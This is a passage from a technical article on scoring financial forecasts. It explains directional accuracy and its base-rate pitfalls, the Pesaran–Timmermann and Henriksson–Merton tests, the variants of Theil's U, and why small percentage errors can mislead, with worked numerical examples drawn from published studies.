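Ties can distort the scores of other forecasts too. Suppose someone fills the 48 hours of each weekend with Friday's last exchange rate, much as Kodeih and colleagues did for the Canadian dollar. A forecaster who tosses a coin every hour will be right in about 60 of the other 120 hours of the week. The DS is then 108/168, or 64 per cent, if ties count as hits, and 60/168, or 36 per cent, if they count as misses.

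The software package documented in ds_utils' *Directional Metrics* leaves out periods with an unchanged price by default, so a forecaster who tosses a coin scores 50 per cent. The user can instead count those periods as misses, or as hits only when the forecast was also for no change. Leaving them out is usually best for a buy-or-sell decision, provided the forecaster reports how many there were.

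### Weighted directional symmetry

DS gives a miss of 0.1 on the wrong side of the last price the same score as a miss of 10. Weighted directional symmetry brings the size of the errors back in. The code in HeuristicLab, an open-source optimisation program, adds up the absolute errors of the forecasts that had the wrong direction and divides by the absolute errors of those that had the right one:

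$$\text{WDS}=\frac{\sum_{\text{wrong direction}}|e_t|}{\sum_{\text{right direction}}|e_t|}$$

Lower scores are better. With the first definition of the forecast change, B scores 0 because it never predicted the wrong direction. C scores 12/3, or 4. A's errors totalled 12.5 on the three days when it predicted the wrong direction and 0.2 on the other two, so it scores 12.5/0.2, or 62.5.

The denominator is a serious flaw because a forecaster can get a better score by being less accurate. If A had forecast 101 on day 1 instead of 101.8, the direction would still have been right and the error would have grown from 0.2 to 1, but A's weighted score would have improved from 62.5 to 12.5. If a forecaster has no error on the days with the right direction, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

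A simpler way to adjust DS is to choose how much each hit and miss counts. *Directional accuracy measures*, from the documentation for another forecasting package, fabletools, lists a default reward of 1 for a correct direction and a default penalty of 0 for an incorrect one. With weights of 1 and −1, B would score 1, A −0.2 and C −0.6. The ranking is the same as for plain DS because only the scale has changed.

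### How often prices rise

A forecaster with no skill can get a DS above 50 per cent by always predicting the more common direction, though such a score is often taken as a sign of skill. In the five-day example the price rose on three days, so predicting "up" every day would have scored the base rate of 60 per cent, higher than A's 40.

The base rate of a share index tends to increase with the horizon. Suppose daily log returns are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The return over $h$ days, $R_h$, is the sum of $h$ daily returns. Its mean is $h\mu$. Variances of independent returns add up, so its variance is $h\sigma^2$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. The price rises if $R_h$ is above zero. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

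$$P(R_h>0)=P\!\left(Z>-\frac{h\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{h}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{h}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that $Z$ is below $x$. The drift grows in proportion to $h$ but the random movement only in proportion to $\sqrt{h}$, so the drift matters more as the horizon lengthens. With a daily mean of 0.03 per cent and a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent, the results are as follows.

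| Horizon (trading days) | Chance of a rise (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 52.7 |
| 21 | 55.5 |
| 126 | 63.2 |
| 252 | 68.3 |

A forecaster who always says "up" can therefore expect a hit rate of 51 per cent at one day and 63 per cent at 126 days, or about six months. The base rate is a small correction at short horizons, but over six months it can account for a score that looks impressive.

An average return of zero does not guarantee a base rate of 50 per cent either. A price with many small rises and a few large falls can rise on most days and still have an average return of zero. Such returns are negatively skewed. For a mean of zero, Christoffersen and Diebold approximate the chance of a rise as 0.5 minus 0.0665 times the skewness, so a skewness of −1 makes it about 57 per cent.

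### Volatility and the chance of a rise

Christoffersen and Diebold use the same formula to show that the sign of a return can be partly predictable even when the average return is constant. Volatility, the standard deviation of returns, changes over time, and calm and turbulent periods tend to last. If the average return is positive, a rise is more likely in a calm period because random movements are less likely to outweigh that average. With the daily mean of 0.03 per cent, the chance of a rise over 63 trading days is 68 per cent if the daily standard deviation stays at 0.5 per cent, and 55 per cent if it stays at 2 per cent.

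The effect almost disappears at a horizon of one day, because the drift is so small. It is also weak at one year, because today's volatility does little to predict volatility many months from now. In simulations with an average return of 10 per cent a year, Christoffersen and Diebold found that the forecast chance of a rise was most closely related to the actual outcome at horizons of 40 to 60 trading days. They also point out that this is consistent with efficient markets, since the expected return never changes.

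However, DS cannot detect this kind of predictability. As long as the average return is positive and returns are normally distributed, the chance of a rise is above 50 per cent in both calm and turbulent periods, so the best call is always "up". A forecaster who knew the volatility perfectly would get the same DS as one who knew nothing and said "up" every time. Only a measure that scores stated probabilities, such as 68 per cent in a calm period and 55 in a turbulent one, could tell them apart.

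### How many forecasts it takes

A hit rate from a limited number of days is also subject to luck. If a forecaster has a true hit rate of $p$ and the days are independent, the standard error of the measured hit rate over $n$ days is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.5$ and 250 days, about a year of trading, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. About 95 per cent of results will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, or roughly 6 points either way, so someone guessing by coin toss will quite often score 54 per cent over a year.

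Telling a hit rate of 52 per cent from one of 50 takes far longer. The 2-point difference equals 1.96 standard errors when $n$ is about 2,400 trading days, or nine and a half years. Even then, a forecaster whose true hit rate is 52 per cent has only about an even chance of a measured rate at least 1.96 standard errors above 50. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 4,900 days.

Overlapping forecasts contain less information than the same number of non-overlapping ones. Making a 126-day forecast every day for a year produces 250 forecasts, but successive ones cover almost the same prices. Only two non-overlapping 126-day periods fit into about a year. Forecasting many shares over the same period does not fully solve the problem, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

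### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

In 1992 the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published a test that accounts for both the base rate and luck. It compares the hit rate with the rate expected if the forecasts were unrelated to the actual directions.

The test starts from three shares. $\hat{P}$ is the share of forecasts with the right direction, $P_y$ the share of periods in which the price rose, and $P_x$ the share in which the forecast was for a rise. If forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, both will be "up" in a share $P_yP_x$ of the periods and both "down" in a share $(1-P_y)(1-P_x)$. The expected hit rate is the sum:

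$$P_*=P_yP_x+(1-P_y)(1-P_x)$$

Suppose prices rise on 60 per cent of days and an unskilled forecaster says "up" on 90 per cent of all days. Then $P_*$, the hit rate expected by chance, is $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1$, or 58 per cent. The yohou documentation equates 0.5 with random guessing because a fair coin would be right 50 per cent of the time however often prices rise, but few forecasters predict rises and falls equally often.

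The next step is to work out how much the gap between $\hat{P}$ and $P_*$ would vary by chance. This takes two variances, because $P_*$ is itself an estimate:

$$V(\hat{P})=\frac{P_*(1-P_*)}{n}$$

$$V(P_*)=\frac{(2P_y-1)^2P_x(1-P_x)+(2P_x-1)^2P_y(1-P_y)}{n}+\frac{4P_yP_x(1-P_y)(1-P_x)}{n^2}$$

The test statistic is the gap divided by its standard error:

$$PT=\frac{\hat{P}-P_*}{\sqrt{V(\hat{P})-V(P_*)}}$$

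If the forecasts have no skill and there are many observations, $PT$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test*, a guide for spreadsheet users, explains that only high values count as evidence of skill. A value above 1.645 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

Suppose the forecaster who says "up" on 90 per cent of days has a hit rate of 62 per cent over 250 days. The two variances are 0.000974 and 0.000630, so the standard error is 0.0186 and $PT$ is 0.04/0.0186, or 2.16. A forecaster with no skill would have less than a 2 per cent chance of doing this well. Saying "up" every day would have scored 60 per cent, only slightly lower. The evidence of skill comes from the 25 days on which the forecaster said "down", because the price fell on 15 of them, when only 10 falls would be expected by chance.

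The test cannot be used if the price always rose or the forecaster always said "up", because the gap and its standard error are then both zero. This is reasonable, since someone who never changes the forecast gives no evidence of being able to tell good days from bad. macroforecast's *direction metrics*, the documentation for an economic forecasting package, recommends reporting the test alongside the plain hit rate. It warns that a constant forecast of growth can score 0.7 on the hit rate, which is not adjusted for how often growth occurs.

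### Henriksson and Merton's condition

Economists had dealt with the same problem a decade earlier when they asked whether fund managers could time the market. Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II*, consider a forecaster who predicts only whether shares will return more than a riskless investment. Let $p_1$ be the chance of a correct forecast when shares do no better than the riskless investment, and $p_2$ the chance when they do better. The forecasts have value to an investor if

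$$p_1+p_2>1$$

A forecaster who always favours shares is right in every good period and wrong in every bad one, so $p_1=0$, $p_2=1$ and the sum is 1. Henriksson and Merton compare such a forecaster to a stopped clock. If shares usually beat the riskless investment, the hit rate will be well above 50 per cent, but investors could learn nothing from the forecasts.

Forecasts with a hit rate below 50 per cent can also be useful. Suppose shares do better in 80 per cent of periods, and a forecaster identifies all the bad periods but only 30 per cent of the good ones. The hit rate is $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.3$, or 44 per cent. Yet $p_1+p_2$ is 1.3, and whenever this forecaster favours shares, they do better. If $p_1+p_2$ is below 1, the forecasts are wrong more often than chance would explain, and an investor who knew this could profit by doing the opposite.

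Henriksson and Merton's test is exact and works for small samples. It takes as given the numbers of rises, falls and "down" forecasts. It then gives the probability that the same number of days as there were "down" forecasts, chosen at random, would include at least as many falls as the forecaster correctly predicted. In the 250-day example, the chance of 15 or more falls among 25 randomly chosen days is 2.7 per cent, a little higher than the Pesaran–Timmermann approximation.

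Under this test, B's perfect score in the five-day example is not significant at the 5 per cent level. The price fell on two of the five days, and B predicted both falls. There are ten ways to choose two days out of five, so a random choice would do as well one time in ten. Treating the forecasts as five tosses of a fair coin would give a probability of 1 in 32, which looks significant. Henriksson and Merton accept this calculation only if there is good reason to believe that the forecaster is equally good at predicting rises and falls.

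Researchers who report DS sometimes give the figures needed to check the condition. *Study of Asian indexes by a newly derived dynamic model* gives separate hit rates for upward and downward trends, as Cao and Tay did for the S&P 500. Cao and Tay's printed formulas divide both rates by the total number of periods, but their results make sense only if each rate has its own denominator. With the original set of inputs, the support vector machine's two rates on the test data were 46.2 and 48.6 per cent. Their sum is 94.8, and the sums for the neural networks were 98.7 and 99.5, all below 100.

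Both tests assume that the periods are independent, and Henriksson and Merton also assume that the chance of a correct forecast does not depend on the size of the move. A forecaster who gets the small moves right and the large ones wrong could pass their test and still lose money.

### Two recent studies of hit rates

The base rate explains much of the apparent success reported in *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026). Cheung adapted TimesFM, a large pretrained forecasting model, to share prices by training a small set of added parameters. An early version had a hit rate of about 80 per cent, but later versions for separate industries fell towards 50, and Cheung doubted the higher figure.

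The hit rate came from only about 45 forecast windows, and the model got the direction right in about 35 of them. Even if the windows were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. Cheung then recreated the conditions on a larger set of shares, training a model on prices from 2014 to 2023 and testing it on prices from 2024 to 2026. These were the hit rates on shares left out of the adapted model's training data.

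| Horizon (trading days) | Always "up" (%) | Adapted TimesFM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68.4 | 55.9 |
| 32 | 62.9 | 52.6 |
| 64 | 63.6 | 53.0 |
| 128 | 70.4 | 62.6 |

A hit rate of 62.6 per cent at 128 days is above 50 per cent but below the base rate of 70.4 per cent. The table also shows why forecasters should measure the base rate on the test data instead of relying on a formula. The mean and standard deviation used earlier imply about a 53 per cent chance of a rise over eight days, but in this test prices rose 68 per cent of the time.

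Cheung's main benchmark covered the shares in the NASDAQ-100 and the S&P 500 over three successive test periods from 2020 to 2026. It scored models by "excess accuracy", their hit rate minus that of always predicting "up" on the same windows. For the version trained on all industries together, excess accuracy ranged from +6.1 to −8.1 points on the NASDAQ-100 and from +1.9 to −1.7 points on the S&P 500, and every margin of error included zero. TimesFM without the extra training did worse than always predicting "up" at every horizon. The extra training reduced its average error on the S&P 500 shares from 16.31 to 15.15, so the price forecasts improved without any clear gain in directional accuracy.

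The study provides stronger evidence against the 80 per cent claim than against the model having any skill. Cheung tested the gap in hit rates using only the windows in which just one of the model and the "up" rule was right. At 128 days, the three S&P 500 test periods had only 5, 5 and 20 such windows, and Cheung draws no conclusion about significance at that horizon. The data also include only companies that were still in the indices at the end, which raises the base rate by leaving out many that did badly.

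Excess accuracy is also a demanding measure. In the earlier example with a base rate of 60 per cent, a forecaster who says "up" on 90 per cent of days needs a hit rate above 58 per cent to show some skill, but above 60 per cent to have positive excess accuracy. A forecaster can therefore score slightly below zero and still have a little information about direction. The Pesaran–Timmermann test would be a fairer check for such skill, while excess accuracy shows whether the forecasts were better than always predicting the more common direction.

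The base rate matters much less at horizons of a few hours. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) reports 918 experiments with nine kinds of neural network on hourly prices for four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indices. Saidd used 270 runs to choose settings and the other 648 to train the final models, repeating each combination of model, market and horizon from three random starting points. The models forecast every hour up to either 4 or 24 hours ahead and were tested on about 4,500 windows per market.

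The mean hit rate was 50.08 per cent. Saidd averaged the results by model, type of market and horizon, and the 54 averages ranged from 49.58 to 50.92 per cent. A hit rate of 50 per cent is a reasonable benchmark here. For the S&P 500, Saidd reports an average hourly return of about 0.002 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.235 per cent, so the chance of a rise is 50.3 per cent if returns are normally distributed. Among 54 averages, chance alone would probably produce one as high as 50.92 per cent.

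Saidd offers two explanations but says that the experiments cannot distinguish between them. Hourly price changes may be unpredictable, or the training may be responsible, since all the models learned by minimising squared error. When the expected change is close to zero, that method favours forecasts close to no change, and whether such a forecast is slightly above or below the last price is largely chance.

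The hit rates also don't show the very large differences in the models' errors. On cryptocurrencies, the worst network, an LSTM, had an average RMSE of 2,399, compared with 315 for the best, ModernTCN, but their hit rates at 24 hours were 50.07 and 49.96 per cent respectively.

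## Theil's U: accuracy as improvement on no change

Anyone who knows today's price can forecast, at no cost, that tomorrow's will be the same. A forecast that takes money or effort to produce should do better than that. Theil's U2 measures whether it does, by dividing the forecast's RMSE by the RMSE of the no-change forecast:

$$U_2=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

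A perfect forecast scores 0 and the no-change forecast scores 1. There is no upper limit. These are the scores in the five-day example.

| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | U2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 45 | 0.64 |
| A | 104.93 | 0.98 |
| No change | 110 | 1.00 |
| B | 149 | 1.16 |

C's RMSE is 36 per cent below that of the no-change forecast. A, which has the best SMAPE, is barely better than no change, and B, which got the direction right every day, is worse.

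Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, based a similar score on the losses of a policy-maker who acts on inaccurate forecasts, assuming that these losses grow with the square of the forecast error. He set the loss from a perfect forecast at 0 and the loss from a no-change forecast at 1. He called a forecast's loss on this scale its "failure", and 1 minus its failure its "success". When only one variable is forecast, the average failure is the square of U2. A policy-maker whose forecasts have negative success on average should ignore them and assume no change.

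Theil applied the idea to official Dutch economic forecasts, in which the predicted changes were on average 70 per cent of the actual ones. If every forecast had fallen short by exactly 30 per cent, each error would have been 0.3 times the actual change, giving a failure of 0.09 and a U2 of 0.3. He warned that these figures were too favourable, because the real errors were more scattered.

### Price units or percentages

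Theil introduced U2 in a 1966 book, where he defined it on predicted and actual changes. If $P_t$ is the predicted change and $A_t$ the actual one, then

$$U_2=\sqrt{\frac{\sum(A_t-P_t)^2}{\sum A_t^2}}$$

When the changes are in price units, this is the same as the first formula, because subtracting yesterday's price from both the forecast and the actual price leaves the error unchanged. When they are percentage changes, each error and each price move is divided by the previous price:

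$$U_2=\sqrt{\frac{\sum\left(\frac{y_t-\hat{y}_t}{y_{t-1}}\right)^2}{\sum\left(\frac{y_t-y_{t-1}}{y_{t-1}}\right)^2}}$$

In the five-day example this version gives 0.64 for C, 0.98 for A and 1.17 for B, almost the same as before. The two versions can differ more over a long period. If a share rises from 10 to 100, a 1 per cent move is ten times larger in price units at the end than at the start, so the first version depends mostly on the later years. The percentage version gives both moves equal weight.

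Some economists also leave out the square root. *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) defines U as the ratio of the mean squared errors, which gives 0.41 for C, 0.95 for A and 1.35 for B. The ranking is the same and 1 still marks the no-change forecast, but C's improvement looks larger.

### The older coefficient, U1

Theil had already used the letter U for a different measure in 1958. U1 divides the RMSE by the combined size of the actual and forecast values:

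$$U_1=\frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum y_t^2}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum\hat{y}_t^2}}$$

U1 runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1. It can't exceed 1 because the root mean square of the difference between two series is never more than the sum of their root mean squares. Its value depends greatly on whether it is applied to levels or to changes, and Signorell notes in *Theil's U Index of Inequality*, the documentation for a statistics package, that Theil left this choice open.

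| Forecast | RMSE | U1 on price levels | U1 on price changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3.00 | 0.014 | 0.37 |
| A | 4.58 | 0.022 | 0.78 |
| No change | 4.69 | 0.023 | 1.00 |
| B | 5.46 | 0.026 | 0.51 |

When U1 is computed on price levels, even the no-change forecast, which takes no skill, looks excellent. The denominator is about twice the price, so U1 is roughly half the typical error as a share of the price. This makes it more similar to SMAPE than to U2. If the same daily moves had started from a price of 1,000 instead of 100, the no-change forecast would have had a U1 of 0.002, and its U2 would still have been 1.

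Applying U1 to changes solves that problem, because the no-change forecast now scores 1, the worst possible score. However, B scores better than A despite its higher RMSE, because B predicted large moves, which increase the denominator, while A predicted small ones.

Bliemel and, separately, the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold criticised U1 in 1973. According to Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, Granger and Newbold objected to any measure that does not always rise and fall with the squared error. Another problem is that if every forecast is zero, the numerator equals the denominator and U1 is 1, however close to zero the actual values were.

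The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* gives an extreme example in which the actual values alternate between −1 and 1 for ten periods. The first set of forecasts is zero in every period but the last, when it is close to zero. The second set is always three times the actual value. The second set has the larger error in every period but the better U1, at 0.50 against 0.96. U2 ranks the two sets correctly, with 0.50 for the first and 1.00 for the second. The Economics Network and Signorell both report that the research favours U2.

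### Scores under the wrong name

Researchers still confuse U1 and U2. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta, 2025) forecasts Indian inflation and reports a measure it calls Theil's U2. The paper describes this measure as a comparison with the no-change forecast, but the formula it prints is U1, so its no-change forecast scores 0.09 one quarter ahead when the U2 would be exactly 1.

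In one of their tests, a neural network called N-BEATS has an RMSE of 2.40, against 0.94 for the no-change forecast, so its U2 is about 2.6. Yet it scores 0.23, which looks good on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, a recurrent neural network has a lower RMSE than ridge regression (1.47 against 1.59) but a worse score (0.16 against 0.15), which is the problem that Granger and Newbold described.

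Agyekum and colleagues use a third formula in their study of the US–Canadian dollar rate, dividing the RMSE by the root mean square of the actual exchange rate. This is Theil's 1966 formula with levels instead of changes, and it gives scores between 0.011 and 0.022. Dividing each RMSE by that of the no-change forecast gives U2 scores from 1.25 for linear regression to 1.95 for exponential smoothing.

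The score of the no-change forecast is a quick way to identify the formula. If it is not 1, the measure is not U2.

An unrelated measure for categories, the uncertainty coefficient, is also called Theil's U. For two sets of categories, such as actual directions $X$ and forecast directions $Y$, it is

$$U(X|Y)=\frac{H(X)-H(X|Y)}{H(X)}$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, a measure of how uncertain the actual direction is, and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known. It runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. B scores 1 in the five-day example, because its forecasts always revealed which way the price would go. A forecaster who was wrong about the direction every day would also score 1, since anyone could reverse the forecasts.

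### The link with R²

The usual R² compares a forecast's squared errors with the variation of the actual prices around their average, $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum(y_t-\bar{y})^2}$$

In effect, the benchmark is a forecaster who always predicts the average price of the test period. Replacing $\bar{y}$ with the previous price, $y_{t-1}$, makes no change the benchmark. The fraction is then the square of U2, so

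$$R^2_{\text{no change}}=1-U_2^2$$

This value corresponds to Theil's "success" and is 0.59 for C, 0.05 for A and −0.35 for B. Small differences in U2 matter near 1. For example, a U2 of 0.995 means that the forecast's squared error was 1 per cent lower than the no-change forecast's.

The usual R² can make a poor price forecast look good, because a price that drifts over a test period is often far from its average but seldom far from its last value. If a study reports the usual R² for both a model and the no-change forecast on the same data, a reader can work out U2. Both have the same denominator, which cancels:

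$$U_2=\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2_{\text{model}}}{1-R^2_{\text{no-change forecast}}}}$$

Kodeih and colleagues give both figures for their exchange-rate forecasts. The last column below comes from this formula.

| Horizon (hours) | R² of best model | R² of no-change forecast | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9150 | 0.9988 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.9039 | 0.9967 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 0.8886 | 0.9916 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 0.8442 | 0.9764 | 2.6 |

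Despite an R² of 0.915, the forecasts have a U2 of 8.4. U2 improves at longer horizons even though the forecasts get worse. Between 1 and 24 hours, the best model's RMSE rose by about a third, while the no-change forecast's RMSE more than quadrupled.

### Splitting the squared error

U2 shows how large the errors are but gives no hint of their cause. Forecasters can learn more by splitting the mean squared error (MSE) into three parts. With $f$ for the forecast, bars for averages, $\sigma$ for standard deviations and $\rho$ for the correlation between forecast and actual values,

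$$\text{MSE}=\underbrace{(\bar{y}-\bar{f})^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{(\sigma_f-\rho\sigma_y)^2}_{\text{regression}}+\underbrace{(1-\rho^2)\sigma_y^2}_{\text{disturbance}}$$

The bias part is the error from forecasting too high or too low on average. The regression part depends on the slope of a straight line fitted to the actual values against the forecasts. A slope below 1 means the forecasts vary too much, so once any bias is removed, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. The disturbance part is the scatter around the line, which no straight-line correction can remove. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, write the regression part as $(1-\beta)^2\sigma_f^2$, where $\beta$ is the slope. The two forms are equal because $\beta=\rho\sigma_y/\sigma_f$.

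| Forecast | Bias (%) | Regression (%) | Disturbance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 21 | 67 |
| B | 7 | 45 | 48 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 90 |

Nearly half of B's squared error comes from the regression part. The slope is 0.28, so when B's forecast was 10 above its own average, the actual price was typically only about 3 above its average. Five days are too few to establish such a pattern, but if it held over a long record, it would be a good reason to scale the forecasts down.

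Bias is easier to correct. Mincer and Zarnowitz studied several sets of business forecasts for the US economy from 1953 to 1963. In one set of consumer spending forecasts, bias accounted for 76 per cent of the squared error. The forecasts averaged 287.6 billion dollars, while actual spending averaged 296.4 billion.

Estima's *UFOREERRORS Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, has an even clearer case. All 14 monthly forecasts missed in the same direction, and bias made up 97 per cent of the squared error. Removing the average error would have cut the RMSE from 2.50 to about 0.41. The page also prints a Theil's U of 9.03, but this figure is unreliable because the sample command lists the forecasts where the instructions call for the actual values. Swapping the two series changes U2, whose denominator should contain only actual price moves, but does not affect the RMSE, U1 or the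 bias share.

Estima uses an older split, which replaces the last two parts with a variance part, $(\sigma_f-\sigma_y)^2$, and a covariance part, $2(1-\rho)\sigma_f\sigma_y$. Users often read a large variance part as a fault, on the view that good forecasts should vary as much as the actual values. Granger and Newbold rejected this view. If a forecaster has used the available information well, the errors are unrelated to the forecasts, and so

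$$\sigma_y^2=\sigma_f^2+\sigma_e^2$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors. The forecasts must therefore vary less than the actual values unless they are perfect. For the changes in a random walk, the best forecast is always zero and does not vary at all. In the Economics Network's example, the variance part is 96 per cent of the squared error for the near-zero forecasts, which suggests a serious fault. The regression part is only 9 per cent.

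### Meese and Rogoff's exchange-rate test

Meese and Rogoff's 1983 study is the classic use of the no-change benchmark. Its economic models, which used variables such as money supplies, output, prices, interest rates and trade balances, forecast exchange rates less accurately than a random walk.

The exchange-rate models failed even with the true future values of these inputs, so the weakness had to lie in the models themselves. The researchers J. Lips and D. B. J. Schouten had earlier replaced the predicted inputs with actual ones in the Dutch forecasts, which improved substantially. Theil, who reported their analysis, concluded that most of the error in those forecasts came from predicting the inputs badly.

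*Bitcoin's Power Law* calls the result one of the most replicated negative findings in empirical macroeconomics. In a review of later research, Agyekum and colleagues report that some models do beat the random walk, including some based on purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates adjust to differences in price levels. But the gains often depend on the currency, the horizon and the measure of error. Models of the US dollar have done better in this century when they include global risk and liquidity as well as monetary variables. Machine-learning models have also improved when economic theory restricts the relationships they can learn, while extra complexity alone has brought small and fragile gains.

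In Agyekum and colleagues' test, linear regression had the U2 closest to 1. They suggest that it learned to give nearly all the weight to the latest exchange rate, which would make its forecasts nearly the same as the no-change forecast.

A U2 near 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a forecast is poor. Diebold and Lopez point out that the random walk is hard to beat for many financial series. A U2 of 0.99 may be close to the best achievable, though only a significance test can distinguish such a small gain from luck.

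### Useful forecasts with a U2 above 1

A forecast can be less accurate than the no-change forecast and still contain useful information. Clements describes a stricter standard from Granger and Newbold, called conditional efficiency. A forecast is conditionally efficient with respect to another if combining the two would be no more accurate than using the first alone. In the five-day example, the no-change forecast fails this test because combining it with B would be more accurate.

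Suppose a forecaster gives B a weight of $\lambda$ and no change a weight of $1-\lambda$. The weight that minimises the squared error is

$$\lambda=\frac{S_N-S_{NB}}{S_N+S_B-2S_{NB}}$$

where $S_N$ and $S_B$ are the sums of squared errors for no change and for B, and $S_{NB}$ is the sum of the products of their errors. Here these are 110, 149 and 40, so $\lambda$ is 70/179, or 0.39. The combined forecast has a U2 of 0.87, although B alone scores 1.16. In practice this means taking B's predicted change each day and multiplying it by 0.39. B's directions were right and its predicted moves were mostly too large.

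This weight was chosen with hindsight, and a real forecaster would have to estimate it from earlier data. But the example shows why a U2 above 1 is a stronger reason to avoid using a forecast unadjusted than to discard it.

### Calm periods

U2 can change a great deal even when the forecast errors stay the same. C missed by exactly 3 every day, but its U2 was 1.90 over the first four days and 0.64 over all five, because the no-change forecast missed by 10 when the price jumped on day 5. Over the first four days, A's U2 was 0.54 and B's was 3.16, so A would have ranked first.

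When prices barely move, the denominator is close to zero and tiny errors produce huge scores. If the price never moves, the denominator is zero and U2 is undefined. Filled-in prices, such as the weekend rates in Kodeih and colleagues' data, have a similar effect.

Averaging U2 over many series is therefore risky. If nine series have a U2 of 0.9 and one calm series has a U2 of 20, the average is 2.8, even though the forecasts beat no change for nine of the ten series. The median, 0.9, better represents the typical result.

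### Choosing the right benchmark

John Lehman and James Knowles, who worked for a committee of the US Congress, objected to Theil's benchmark in a comment published with his 1960 paper. They argued that no method is naive in itself, because a naive method is one chosen without regard to how well it suits the task. A comparison may therefore prove little unless the benchmark is naive for the particular forecasting problem.

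A no-change forecast can also be too easy to beat when prices follow a daily pattern, as electricity prices do. Suppose the price is usually about 60 in the morning, 40 at midday, 80 in the evening and 50 at night. A no-change forecast from one period to the next would miss by about 20, 40, 30 and 10, for an RMSE of 27.4. A model that is always off by 10 would have a U2 of 0.37. But if the equally simple forecast of repeating the price from the same time yesterday gives errors of 4, the model's RMSE is 2.5 times as large. For seasonal prices, the denominator should use the price from the same hour of the previous day or week, and the forecaster should disclose this because the result is no longer U2 in the strict sense.

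Clements reports that Granger and Newbold wanted harder benchmarks and thought economic models should have to compete with statistical forecasts based on a series' own past. Mincer and Zarnowitz used extrapolations from past values as benchmarks. A model that beats a no-change forecast may still lose to one of these.

The no-change forecast must also have the same horizon as the model's forecast, so for a forecast $h$ periods ahead, the denominator of U2 should contain $y_t-y_{t-h}$. In a random walk, the no-change forecast's RMSE is proportional to $\sqrt{h}$. If the benchmark were a one-hour no-change forecast, a 24-hour no-change forecast would score about $\sqrt{24}$, or 4.9. In Kodeih and colleagues' data, that score would be 4.4, and their best 24-hour model would score 11.4 instead of 2.6. They avoid this by using the same horizon for both forecasts.

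U2 can overstate a forecaster's skill when prices are averaged over time. Agyekum and colleagues forecast the average exchange rate for each month, and their no-change forecast is the previous month's average. By the end of the month, however, a forecaster also knows the latest daily rate. If the daily rate is a random walk and each month has 21 trading days, forecasting next month's average with the last daily rate gives a U2 of about 0.73 against the previous month's average. This forecast also assumes no change, and it does better only because it starts from a more recent price.

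## Whether a small percentage error means a good forecast

A forecast can have a percentage error well below 1 per cent and still be less accurate than a forecast of no change. SMAPE compares errors with the price, and most prices barely change over a day or an hour. Whether an error of 0.8 per cent is good depends on how far the price normally moves, which SMAPE does not measure.

### Units, price level and volatility

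Forecasters call many measures "scale-free", but the word can mean three things. A measure is free of units if converting every price from dollars to cents doesn't change it. It is independent of the price level if adding a constant to every price and forecast doesn't change it. It adjusts for volatility if doubling both the price changes and the forecast errors doesn't change it.

Percentage errors are free of units but have neither of the other properties. *An Introductory Study on Time Series Modeling and Forecasting* (2013) notes that MAPE does not depend on the scale of measurement, but that transforming the data changes it. The table shows the effect on forecaster A's scores in the five-day example. The last column gives the scores after doubling the distance of every price and forecast from the starting price of 100.

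| Measure | Original | In cents | 900 added | Moves doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.54 | 254 | 2.54 | 5.08 |
| RMSE | 4.58 | 458 | 4.58 | 9.16 |
| SMAPE (%) | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.25 | 4.55 |
| MASE | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| DS (%) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| U2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

DS has all three properties because it doesn't depend on the size of moves. U2 has them because its numerator and denominator change in the same proportion. MASE also has them, provided the moves in the training data double too.

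Adding 900 to all the actual and forecast prices makes every forecast look excellent on SMAPE. Forecast B's SMAPE falls from 5.22 to 0.54 per cent, but its U2 of 1.16 means it is still worse than the no-change forecast.

Constants like this occur in practice. A fixed tax per litre raises the level of a fuel price without changing its daily moves, so forecasts of the taxed price have a lower SMAPE than forecasts of the price before tax. Data suppliers who join successive futures contracts into one series often add a constant to the older prices to remove the jump at each changeover. Percentage errors on those older prices then depend on an arbitrary number.

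### How low the no-change forecast can score

Because SMAPE on prices is nearly the mean absolute error of the implied log returns, the no-change forecast, which implies a return of zero, has a SMAPE close to the average absolute return. Suppose log returns are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per cent a period. Over $h$ periods the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$, and the average absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

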